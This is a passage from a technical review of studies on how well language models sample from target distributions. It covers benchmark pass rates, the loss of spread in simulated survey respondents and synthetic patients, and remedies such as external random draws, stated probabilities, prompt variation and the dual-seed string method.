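| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 74.2% | 42.5% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.3% | 68.5% | 37.6% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.7% | 58.6% | 34.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 63.0% | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 33.8% | 8.7% | 4.7% |

High scores at N = 10 are weak evidence that a model's answers vary enough. A model that always answers with the median of a continuous target has a KS statistic of 0.5, which passes with 10 values and narrowly fails with 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score falls by more than half from N = 10 to N = 20, as expected if its answers were often plausible but nearly identical. At N = 1, any answer passes, because even the lowest possible p-value, about 0.0002, is high enough to pass. The paper is therefore wrong to treat the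 perfect scores at N = 1 as confirmation that every model can produce a plausible value.

The scores at N = 100 also depend heavily on the type of problem.

| Model | Words | Code | Real-world | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 40.3% | 28.1% | 3.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 21.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.3% | 28.1% | 36.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 12.6% | 14.4% | 31.0% | 36.8% |
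| GPT-5.4 | 10.5% | 25.6% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0% |

The columns for words and code are swapped in an appendix to the paper, but only the version above matches the number of problems of each type.

The two smaller categories are less reliable measures. The shuffling score depends only on which item comes first, so a model could pass while always leaving the other items in the same order. Some real-world problems have no clear target. One shows a program that compares two packets' delays but leaves out the function that makes the delays vary. In another, the target distribution consists of GPT-4o's own answers to a question.

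The results for wide and narrow target distributions are more relevant to variance collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 9.6% of the problems with a narrow target but only 0.5% of those with a wide one, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast passed 11.6% and 0.5%. GPT-4o did almost equally well on both, at 27.3% and 25.0%, so wide targets are not much harder for every model.

Size does not explain the ranking, since Qwen3.5-2B scored 17.7% and a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 3.4%. Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that some large models score badly because of their mixture-of-experts design, which sends each input through only part of the network. But Nemotron-3-Super and DeepSeek-V3.2 share that design and are among the three best models in the table.

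Instruction tuning is a more likely cause. The paper reports that tuning slightly improved the pass rate, but its other tables show that the authors misread the direction of the change. On the problems in words and code, the base version had a higher pass rate than the tuned version for all three models compared: 16.6% against 13.3% for Qwen3.5-2B, 11.3% against 2.8% for Llama-3.2-1B, and 17.8% against 16.6% for Ministral-3-3B.

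Asking for short lists helped more than any other change that Abaskohi and colleagues tried. They asked four models for 10 or 35 values per call and combined the replies until they had 100 values for each problem in words or code.

| Model | One value per call | Ten per call | 35 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 34.9% | 52.0% | 41.2% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 16.3% | 30.7% | 26.9% |
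| OLMo-3-7B | 6.3% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.3% |

Asking for ten values per call raised Nemotron's pass rate by half and almost quadrupled OLMo-3's. It did not help Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the four models, perhaps because that model repeated values or gave values outside the valid range. Lists of more than 35 values were impractical because the models skipped values or stopped early.

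When only the first 20 values were used, however, Nemotron's pass rate fell by 15.5 percentage points if it wrote 35 values per call. All 20 then came from the start of a single list, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that lists begin with values in a narrow range.

### What reasoning changes

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer. This might help, because a model could work through a proper sampling procedure. Abaskohi and colleagues gave four models up to 4,096 tokens per answer, nearly all of them available for reasoning, and tested the models on the problems in words and code.

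| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Numbers taken from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 35.4% | 36.4% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.9% | 23.4% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.0% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5.8% |

The gains were small, at most 3.5 percentage points. For the last column, the researchers tested the numbers in the reasoning text instead of the final answers. In Nemotron and DeepSeek, these numbers matched the target much less well than the final answers did, probably because the reasoning repeated the same candidates. In Qwen3.5-35B, they matched it better. Its reasoning contained a wider range of numbers than its final answers, which tended to repeat a single value.

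Reasoning can increase the variation in a model's choices without making them random. In Gu and colleagues' test with numbers from 1 to 100, Qwen3-8B always answered 42 without reasoning. Its answers varied when it reasoned, but they were still far from uniform.

Jang and colleagues explain why step-by-step reasoning cannot solve the problem. To sample from a target distribution, the model must first produce a random number, which it then converts into a draw. For example, it could choose a height by picking a whole number from 1 to 100 and returning the height at that percentile of the target. GPT-4o picks 42 in 78% of calls, and the 42nd percentile of the height target is 167 cm. Even if every later step were correct, the model would return 167 cm in at least 78% of calls.

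In a published reply to a request for a random letter, Qwen3-14B chose 1234 as a starting number, squared it, took four digits from the middle of the result and converted them into the letter m. Any call that starts from 1234 and follows the same steps will also end at m. Replacing the number with a string of random characters does not avoid the problem. When Guo and colleagues tested a method of this kind on Qwen3.5-27B, many of the supposedly independent strings began with the same eight characters.

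The models often described the target distribution correctly in the same reply that failed to match it. In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 usually named the right distribution when asked, but their lists seldom passed the tests. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each digit a probability of one in ten and included a claim that a random number generator had produced a 3. The model had no such generator, and it answered 8. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which may have introduced the mismatch between 3 and 8, but that would not explain the uneven answers over 1,024 calls.

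Guo and colleagues describe the failure as one of execution rather than knowledge. That description fits problems that state a normal distribution, but some problems in UnpredictaBench also required models to work out the distribution. Nemotron passed 41.4% of problems that named or directly described the distribution and 26.4% of those that left it implicit. GPT-5.4 did better on the implicit problems, passing 20.1% of them and 14.2% of the others, so identifying the distribution was evidently not its main difficulty.

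The models in all these tests date from 2023 to about mid-2026, and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o passed more distributions than GPT-5.2 in Zhao and colleagues' lists, and more problems than GPT-5.4 in UnpredictaBench.

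## Generated populations when no distribution is stated

A request for "a patient in the UK" contains no percentages, so the target distribution has to come from real data. A model that misses it may have learned the wrong distribution, or learned the right one but failed to sample from it. The generated patients alone rarely show which error occurred, because either could make most of them about 45 years old.

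### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

Asking the same model for both single answers and percentages helps to separate the two errors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) did this in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using 10 questions from a US social survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent by age, sex, education and a few other details. In one version the model picked an answer, and in the other it gave a probability for every option. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's pooled answers and those of the human population, where 0 is a perfect match.

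| Model | US survey: single answers | US survey: probabilities | World survey: single answers | World survey: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

The last figure for Llama-3.1-8B is unreliable because 85% of its replies were unusable. In every other comparison, the stated probabilities came much closer to the human distribution than the single answers did. With about 100 respondents per question, chance would add only about 0.005 to the error for a question with four options. Most of the error in the single answers therefore arose during sampling.

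The models' knowledge was also imperfect. For a question that splits people 50/50, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to a split of about 62/38, and 0.090 to about 83/17. Chen and colleagues describe the lower values as essentially the human distribution, which is generous given that the error could be as large as 12 percentage points.

A test with synthetic surgical patients produced the opposite result, with plenty of variation but the wrong distribution. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o for a table of 6,166 patients, first without any statistics and then with the mean, SD and range of age, height and weight for real patients at a Korean hospital. The table below gives each mean with its SD in brackets. The SDs are not in the paper but follow from its confidence intervals.

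| Attribute | Real patients | GPT-4o, no statistics | GPT-4o, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 57.7 (14.4) | 53.5 (20.8) | 58.0 (14.2) |
| Height (cm) | 162.5 (8.6) | 174.5 (14.2) | 162.4 (8.4) |
| Weight (kg) | 61.8 (11.6) | 97.4 (30.4) | 61.7 (11.4) |
| Body mass index | 23.3 (3.6) | 32.6 (11.6) | 23.6 (5.2) |

When the prompt gave no statistics, the SD of the generated heights was about 1.65 times that of the real ones. The generated heights ranged from 150 to 199 cm, and their mean and SD were almost exactly those of an even spread over that range. The same was true of age and weight. Half of the generated patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real ones, and half needed a blood transfusion, compared with 5%.

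GPT-4o probably wrote and ran a short program to generate the table. Barr and colleagues used the chat service, which delivered the table as an Excel file. A program's random number generator doesn't favour particular heights. GPT-4o may well have learned that most surgical patients don't have diabetes, but a program that picks "yes" or "no" at random doesn't use that knowledge.

Supplying the statistics corrected each column but not the relationship between columns. The link between height and weight keeps body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) within a fairly narrow range. In the second table its SD was 5.2, about what drawing height and weight independently would give, instead of 3.6. Barr and colleagues did not test whether such relationships were preserved.

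### Invented patients and personas

Patients look very different when a model writes them directly, without a program. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, had two older OpenAI models invent 250 UK patients each for medical teaching. GPT-3.5 put 59% of its patients in the 35–39 age group. The other model, which the paper calls GPT-4-mini, put 71% in the 45–49 group. Neither produced anyone under 25 or over 56, although 18% of people in the census figures are 65 or older.

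The published age groups suggest that GPT-4-mini's patients had a mean age of about 43, close to the census mean of about 41, but an SD of only about 7 years, compared with 24 in the census (an SD ratio of 0.3). Of the 250 patients, 93% were male and 211 had the surname Smith, and the model used nine different full names in total.

The census is a debatable target because real patients are older than the general population and teaching cases usually feature adults. But any reasonable target would include some people over 56. The study did not ask the models for the UK's age distribution, so it cannot show how much of the error came from a lack of knowledge.

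For occupations, the training text itself may overrepresent professionals. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that professionals made up 27% to 62% of the people invented by different language models, but only 10% of the world's workforce. In a large collection of digitised books, they accounted for 52% of all mentions of the occupations studied. A model that matched the proportions in such text would still invent too many professionals, such as lawyers and doctors. Training text could similarly overrepresent young people in big cities, which may help explain why the personas in *The Personality Trap* had an average age between 28 and 32 and mostly lived in major US cities.

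These errors accumulate as a model writes more of each person's description. For *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took people's age, sex, race and state from US census data and had six open models add further attributes. They generated about a million personas and asked models to vote and answer surveys as those people. In the main election test with Llama-3.1-70B, the personas based only on census data came closest to the real 2024 result. The simulated votes moved further left as the model added more detail, and with free-form descriptions every state voted Democratic.

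### Spread between groups and within groups

A generated population can keep the differences between groups but lose the variation within them. Suppose a population is half men and half women, men average 176 cm, women average 163 cm, and heights within each sex have an SD of 7 cm. This SD is realistic, since *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* (2025) lists SDs of 7.1 to 7.5 cm for men in each age group from 20 to 49 and 6.5 cm for women in their thirties.

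The formula used for the coat experiment adds the variance within each sex (7² = 49) to the variance between the sexes (0.25 × 13² = 42.25). The total variance is 91.25, so the overall SD is about 9.6 cm. The table compares this population with four that a model might generate.

| Population | SD within each sex | Overall SD | SD ratio | Share of variance due to sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 cm | 9.6 cm | 1.00 | 46% |
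| Too little spread within each sex | 2.1 cm | 6.8 cm | 0.72 | 91% |
| Everyone has the typical height for their sex | 0 cm | 6.5 cm | 0.68 | 100% |
| Men only, with the correct spread | 7 cm | 7.0 cm | 0.73 | 0% |
| Men only, all 176 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 | – |

The three populations in the middle have almost the same SD ratio but very different faults. In the third row, the model generates only two heights, yet the SD is still 68% of the correct value. Giving the model varied descriptions can therefore make the overall spread look acceptable even if everyone with the same description has the same height.

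### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers noticed the lack of variation soon after they began using language models as experimental subjects. Aher et al. (2023) repeated classic psychology experiments with simulated participants. When asked to estimate general-knowledge quantities, some of the newer models tended to give the exact answer, whereas people's guesses vary widely. Bisbee et al. (2024) compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that the averages could be close, but the simulated answers varied too little.

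Tsai and Lai (2026) give more precise measurements in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*. They reran six marketing experiments with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini in place of people. Each simulated consumer had an age, a gender and a location, saw an image such as a logo, and rated it in a separate conversation at a temperature of 1. The original studies reported human SDs for eight experimental conditions. On average across these conditions, the SD of GPT-4o-mini's ratings was 0.43 to 0.50 times the human SD, and that of GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.34 to 0.35 times, depending on the format of the prompt. In one condition, all 35 of GPT-5.4-mini's simulated consumers rated a sofa's durability as exactly 7.

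Tsai and Lai also added the original study's findings to the prompt, which raised the ratio for one model and lowered it for the other. One set-up had an average ratio close to 1, but they attribute that to a single outlying condition and conclude that no set-up reproduced even half of the human spread.

Simulated consumers can differ because their descriptions differ or because the model gives varied answers to the same description. *Answering the persona, not the person* measures these two sources of variation separately. For each of 14,000 people in a European survey, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received 31 facts about the person, including country, age, income and personal values, and answered 15 attitude questions. A regression estimated how much of the variance in the answers those facts explain. The table expresses each variance as a fraction of the total human variance.

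| Source of variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the description | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by it | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The square roots of the totals give overall SD ratios of about 0.93 for Gemini and 0.78 for GPT-5-mini. These seem good, but the ratios for the unexplained part are only 0.56 and 0.43. As in the height example, differences between descriptions made up for much of the missing variation.

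Gemini's result is partly due to the set-up, since the researchers ran it at a temperature of 0, where it should nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt. GPT-5-mini ran at its fixed default temperature of 1. When the researchers asked it the same questions three times for each of 1,000 descriptions, the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the descriptions left unexplained. That is an SD ratio of about 0.35, close to the figure for GPT-5.4-mini in the marketing experiments.

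The survey benchmark by Chen and colleagues shows the same imbalance. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variance in the models' answers. An increase from 1.5% to 67% means that the ratio of between-group to within-group variance grew about 130-fold. If the gaps between political groups had stayed realistic, the SD of answers within each group would have to be less than a tenth of its real value. Chen and colleagues report gaps up to four times too wide, and with gaps that wide, the SD within groups would have to be about 35% of its real value.

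Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of the common worry that models flatten the differences between groups. The two observations are compatible, because a model can exaggerate how conservatives differ from liberals while making all conservatives alike.

The models' stated probabilities also had this error. On the US survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically overstated the share of variance due to group membership by 0.081 in single answers and by 0.104 in stated probabilities. So the model represented the whole population fairly well but made each group too extreme, and better sampling would not correct that.

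### Generated health surveys that came close

Some generated populations match real ones well. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each generate records of 6,220 adults in Colorado and 3,044 in Mississippi, without giving them any proportions. They then compared 14 attributes with data from a large US health survey. Averaged over both models and states, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was below 0.001 for sex, 0.010 for age and 0.015 for body mass index. The models also reproduced Colorado's healthier profile.

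The method differed from the patient and consumer studies in several ways that could explain this success:

- Each call returned a list of 75 records.
- The prompt named the health survey, whose published results were probably in the training data, and told the model to make the distributions as realistic as possible.
- The model chose from coded categories, such as an age band, instead of writing an exact number.

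The categories also made the test easier to pass, because the divergence would be the same even if every person in the normal weight band had a body mass index of exactly 22. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown, but the gains from lists in other experiments suggest that the batches mattered.

Even with these advantages, the models did badly on some attributes. The divergence for health insurance was 0.129, and GPT-4.1 generated no uninsured people. Income, diabetes and heart disease were also harder to match than age or sex.

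A close match to the real population can also come from software other than the language model. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million Korean personas released by NVIDIA. The share of personas in each combination of sex, age band and province was within 1.81 percentage points of the share in the April 2026 population register, and within 0.56 points of the share among Korean nationals in the 2024 census. A statistical model had chosen these attributes and a language model only wrote the descriptions, so the match is not evidence that language models can sample a population.

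### What lost spread does to later analysis

The standard error of a mean is the SD divided by the square root of the sample size. If the simulated SD is 0.4 times the human SD, the standard error is also 0.4 times as large as it should be, so 100 simulated people appear to give the precision of 625 real ones. This is misleading because the simulated mean may be wrong. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that the models' average answers were typically 0.44 to 0.50 human SDs away from the real averages. With 1,000 simulated respondents, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.06 human SDs or less, so the interval would usually miss the true value by a wide margin. Adding more simulated respondents would narrow the interval but would not correct the error in the mean.

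A few real people can give a better estimate of a population's average than any number of simulated ones. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compared six models with World Values Survey respondents in four countries. The average of 16 randomly chosen people was closer to the true average than the simulated data in more than 86% of cases. This fits the figures above, because the mean of 16 people has a standard error of 0.25 SDs.

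Too little variation also inflates standardised effect sizes such as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' means by their SD. If a model gets the difference right but has an SD ratio of 0.4, d is 2.5 times too large. This inflation can also hide a difference that is too small. GPT-5.4-mini rated a sofa as more comfortable when it came with a round logo, and the logo accounted for 7.4% of the variance in its ratings, close to the 7.1% in people's. If its sofa ratings varied less than people's, as its ratings did on average, the logo shifted them by fewer points than it shifted people's.

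Researchers who use simulated people to plan a study could recruit far too few participants. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on a rating scale where real answers have an SD of 1.5, they need about 141 people in each group. If they relied on a simulated pilot with an SD of 0.6, they would calculate that they need only 23 per group, and a study of that size would detect the difference only about 20% of the time.

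Models also distort the relationships between answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete questionnaires about work. The SD of the answers within a single questionnaire was 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people, so each simulated employee used a narrower part of the scale. The study also tested seven paths by which one attitude might influence another through a third. None was significant in the human data, but four were significant in the simulated data. Regressions fitted to simulated employees predicted real employees' answers worse than guessing the average for everyone.

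Exaggerated differences between groups can lead a company to market to the wrong customers. Chen and colleagues calculated that a team relying on the simulated answers would target the wrong demographic group in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the world survey, the simulated groups differed widely when the real groups hardly differed.

Rare cases disappear first. In the height example, about 11 in 1,000 people are taller than 190 cm and about 16 are shorter than 150 cm. If the SD within each sex falls to 2.1 cm, a sample of 1,000 will almost never include anyone that tall or that short, although the overall SD ratio is still 0.72. Common answers can also disappear. In the European survey, 20% of people were not at all interested in politics, but the models gave that answer 0.1% of the time.

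Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Anderson and colleagues did this with their generated records to match census figures for age, sex, race, income and education. Reweighting improved the match for many attributes, including insurance overall, but GPT-4.1's populations still had no uninsured people, because reweighting cannot add records that were never generated.

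## What restores the spread

Raising the temperature recovers only part of the lost spread, and when the model generates a list of values, those values depend on one another. Other remedies are to supply randomness from outside the model, ask the model for probabilities instead of a sampled value, vary the prompt, or retrain the model.

### Drawing the value outside the model

A program can draw each height itself and leave only the writing to the model. For the height target, it draws a number z from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, then calculates

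height = 169 + 10z

A program can generate heights by drawing random numbers from a standard normal distribution, multiplying each by 10 and adding 169, so draws of −1.3, 0.2 and 2.1 become 156, 171 and 190 cm. It can pick the coat colour with a random whole number from 1 to 7. It then puts both values into a separate prompt for each person, such as "Describe a person who is 156 cm tall and wears a green coat." The heights have the correct spread whatever the model's probabilities are, and each draw is independent of the others.

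The program should draw related attributes together. For example, it should draw a person's sex first and then a height from the distribution for that sex. With real data, it can pick whole records at random, which preserves the link between height and weight that GPT-4o lost in the table of surgical patients.

Random draws can leave gaps in a small collection. A developer who needs only ten people could use the heights at the 5th, 15th, 25th and so on up to the 95th percentile, in random order. These heights run from about 153 to 185 cm and cover the range evenly, but they are not independent draws.

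This method controls only the attributes the program draws. If the model still chooses the names and ages, those can be as repetitive as before. The model may also make nearly all the short people women, or change the height it was given. A program can catch a changed height if each reply must start with the values in brackets, as in the coat experiment. Neither that experiment nor its replication tested descriptions written around an inserted height, so they do not show how often these problems occur.

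### Letting the model run code

A model with a code tool can call a random number generator, but the results depend on the generator's seed, the number it starts from. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python tool and asked for random digits. The models wrote suitable code, but the digits were still strongly biased, probably because the tool started every run from the same seed.

Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes left that seed out of their code. Calls made at almost the same moment could also get the same seed. Models sometimes choose a fixed seed themselves. In one published reply, Qwen3-32B suggested code with the seed 42, which would print the same list on every run.

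Gu and colleagues propose giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls. A program that draws all the heights in one run already works this way.

### Converting a random number

Another option is to put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and have the model convert it into a draw. For seven equally likely colours, the model multiplies the number by 7 and rounds down. For example, 0.639 gives 4.47, which rounds down to 4, or green in the list of coat colours, counting from 0. For a height, the model finds the height with that fraction of the target distribution below it. For 0.025, this is 1.96 SDs below the mean, or about 149 cm.

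Gu and colleagues tested this with six sizes of Qwen3, named by their billions of parameters. The table gives the p-values, and any value above 0.05 is a pass.

| Target | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9, equal shares | 0.00 | 0.0002 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Normal distribution | 2 × 10⁻²³² | 10⁻¹⁸⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The four identical values for digits suggest that these models received the same random numbers and converted them all correctly. Converting to a normal distribution is harder because there is no simple formula, but the models with 8 billion or more parameters managed it.

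A random number does not restore the spread if the model has to invent it. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time by stating a number between 0 and 1, then answering A if it was below 0.70 and B otherwise. Over 200 calls, the stated numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. With five options that had unequal target shares, GPT-4o's answer matched the number it had stated in only 20% of calls.

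Gu and colleagues also had models work through a random number generator by hand, without a code tool. The prompt supplied a seed and the generator's code, which computes

state = (1103515245 × seed + 12345) mod 2147483648

"Mod" means the remainder after division, and the last digit of the state is the random digit. Seed 1000 gives a state of 1,856,145,921, so the digit is 1. Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit in 21% of calls, Qwen3-4B in 93% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 94%. For a normal distribution, the generator has to run twice, and the second run multiplies two very large numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than 5% of its answers right on this task, and its draws failed the test.

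The digits produced by hand matched the target more closely than truly random digits usually do, with p-values of 1.00 for both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The seeds probably explain this. The paper suggests using the call number plus a constant as the seed, but raising the seed by 1 always moves this generator's digit forward by either 5 or 7 places, wrapping from 9 to 0. Seeds 1000 to 1009 give 1, 8, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9 and 6, each digit exactly once. An attacker who knew the method could predict every digit.

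When the target distribution is stated, a developer who already has a random number can turn it into a height with one line of code, so asking the model to do it only adds computation and possible errors. Having the model convert the number is more useful when it has to work out the distribution itself, as an agent might when deciding how often to inspect each server.

### Asking for the distribution

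A model can often state probabilities that its answers don't follow when it gives one answer per call. Jang and colleagues tested ten prompts for GPT-4o on five category targets. Eight asked for one answer per call, and some of these also told the model about its measured bias, showed it 20 example draws or led it through the steps of sampling. The mean total variation distance (TV) from the target was 0.52 for the plain request and 0.43 for the best of the other single-answer prompts. It fell to 0.03 when the model stated the probability of every option and a program made 200 draws from them.

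These prompts already contained the target percentages, so GPT-4o only had to repeat them, and chance alone would explain the remaining 0.03.

A test with 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, all with five-point answer scales, was harder because the prompts contained no percentages. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, the mean TV from the real answers was 0.46. Matching the simulated people to the actual respondents did not help (0.48). When GPT-4o instead described the whole population's distribution in a single call per question, the mean TV was 0.22. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were still closer to the real answers than the simulated answers were (0.34 against 0.49).

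With a TV of 0.22, more than a fifth of the answers are still in the wrong category, and drawing from the stated probabilities reproduces that error. For the height of an adult in France, a program could ask the model for the share of people in each 5 cm band, draw a band using those shares and then draw a height within it. If the model's shares imply an SD of 7 cm when the real SD is 9.6 cm, the generated heights will also have an SD of about 7 cm. Jang and colleagues tested only categories, so their results do not show how well models describe heights.

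Verbalized Sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, extends the idea to longer answers. The model writes several candidate answers with a probability for each, and a program can then draw one. On the Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between this method (0.23) and their own request for probabilities (0.22). With open-ended requests, the program can only draw answers that the model listed, so five candidate heights, for example, cannot represent the full range of adults.

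Different models can also give very different distributions for the same request. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports. Any two sizes of Llama gave the same five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. This measure is strict because one different airport counts as a disagreement, but the full distributions also differed more between sizes than between versions of the prompt.

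The width of the distribution also varied between models. Over 20 requests about flights from Indianapolis, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters named 100 destinations, the one with 70 billion named 32, and the one with 405 billion named 54. Huang and colleagues did not compare the answers with real travel data, so we cannot tell from the study which model was best. Each model's top destinations settled after a few requests, but the models disagreed with one another, so a model's description can be stable without being right. Stated probabilities can also exaggerate the differences between groups, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did on the US social survey.

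### Varying the prompt

Some applications need a separate answer from each simulated person, for example when later steps in a simulation depend on it. For these cases, Jang and colleagues developed a method that changes the prompt at random from call to call without increasing the number of calls. It uses four orders for the answer options, three wordings of the question and three ways of presenting the person's description, giving 36 combinations.

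Without these changes, all 50 repeated calls returned the same answer for 57% of the examined pairs of person and question. The table compares the method with the two approaches described above on the 100 Pew questions, using mean TV.

| Model | Fixed prompt, 100 people | Varied prompt, 100 people | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
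| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Varying the prompt reduced GPT-4o's error by 21% and the three small models' errors by more than a third. But when a model nearly always gives the same answer, almost any added variation, even random noise, brings its answers closer to real survey results.

Jang and colleagues therefore checked whether the added variation was meaningful or just noise, which would blur the differences between groups. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans matched the real gap better, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. In two Qwen models, the pooled answers were also closer to the distribution the model described than to equal shares. The difference was modest (a distance of 0.29 against 0.36 for Qwen3-8B), so part of the gain may come from answers becoming more even.

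A request for a height has no answer options to reorder, so the main thing left to vary is the wording. In open-ended survey tasks, rewording alone made answers much more varied, while changes to spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. But the spread this produces doesn't depend on the target spread. If three wordings always led a model to answer 165, 170 and 175 cm respectively, using them equally often would give an SD of 4.1 cm, whether the target SD was 5 cm or 10 cm.

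### Comparing two random strings

The dual-seed method, which Guo and colleagues published in August 2026, gets its randomness from the model's own text. A single "random" string is a poor source because models favour certain characters. When asked for random strings, Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. The dual-seed method compares two strings so that this preference largely cancels out:

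1. The model writes two strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one.
2. It compares them position by position, using the characters' standard numeric codes. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 results as a binary number N and calculates u = N / 65,536, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. It converts u into a draw from the target.

If the results are 1, 0, 1, 1 and then twelve zeros, N is 45,056 and u is 0.6875. The corresponding height is about 174 cm.

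The two strings share the same preferences, so if they are independent, either one is equally likely to have the higher character. Ties count as 0, which makes a 1 slightly less likely:

P(1) = (1 − γ) / 2

Here γ is the chance that two characters match. Its measured values were about 0.02, so a 1 should appear in about 49% of positions. If the positions were independent, this imbalance would add less than 0.02 to the KS statistic.

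The table shows KS statistics for a normal distribution, from five runs of 200 separate calls. The single-string method is String Seed of Thought, an earlier technique that lets the model decide how to turn the string into a draw.

| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.653 | 0.476 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.485 | 0.232 | 0.095 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.185 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
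| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.234 | 0.120 |
| Correct sampler (typical) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Across five distributions and five models, the dual-seed method had the lowest KS statistic in 24 of 25 cases.

Guo and colleagues also ran the coat task without shuffling on Qwen3.5-9B. The SD of the heights rose from 6.2 to 11.9 cm, overshooting the target of 10 cm, while the KS statistic fell only from 0.167 to 0.135. The SD also varied by 2.3 cm between runs, compared with about 0.5 cm for a correct sampler, so a few extreme heights probably contributed to the overshoot. The first two binary digits may also have matched too often, which would put too many heights below 162 cm or above 176 cm.

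The other attributes improved too. The share of men rose from 22% to 52%, close to the target of 49.5%. The TV for coat colours, calculated from the published shares, fell from 0.27 to 0.17, but brown still appeared on only 5% of coats instead of 14%.

Most of the remaining error in the number tests came from the strings. Before shuffling, 53% of Claude Opus 4.6's strings shared their first four characters with another of its strings. Replacing the model's strings with ones from a Python generator gave the lowest KS statistic in every case tested. For Claude Opus 4.6 and a uniform target, the statistic fell from 0.137 to 0.055, about what a correct sampler would achieve. A developer who can run such a generator doesn't need the strings, so the method mainly suits settings where only the model is available.

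Arithmetic was usually a smaller problem. MiniMax-M2.5 compared the two strings correctly in fewer than a quarter of its replies, but its wrong results varied enough to leave the distribution almost unchanged. For one skewed distribution, however, Claude Opus 4.6's errors in the final conversion raised the KS statistic from 0.120 to 0.216. Each draw also requires much more text than a direct answer. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for security, because an attacker may be able to predict the strings.

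### Fine-tuning on data from the target

Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities themselves. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues reported that training on enough human answers brought the variety of a model's answers close to that of people's. They measure variety with the collision ratio

R = C(q) / C(p)

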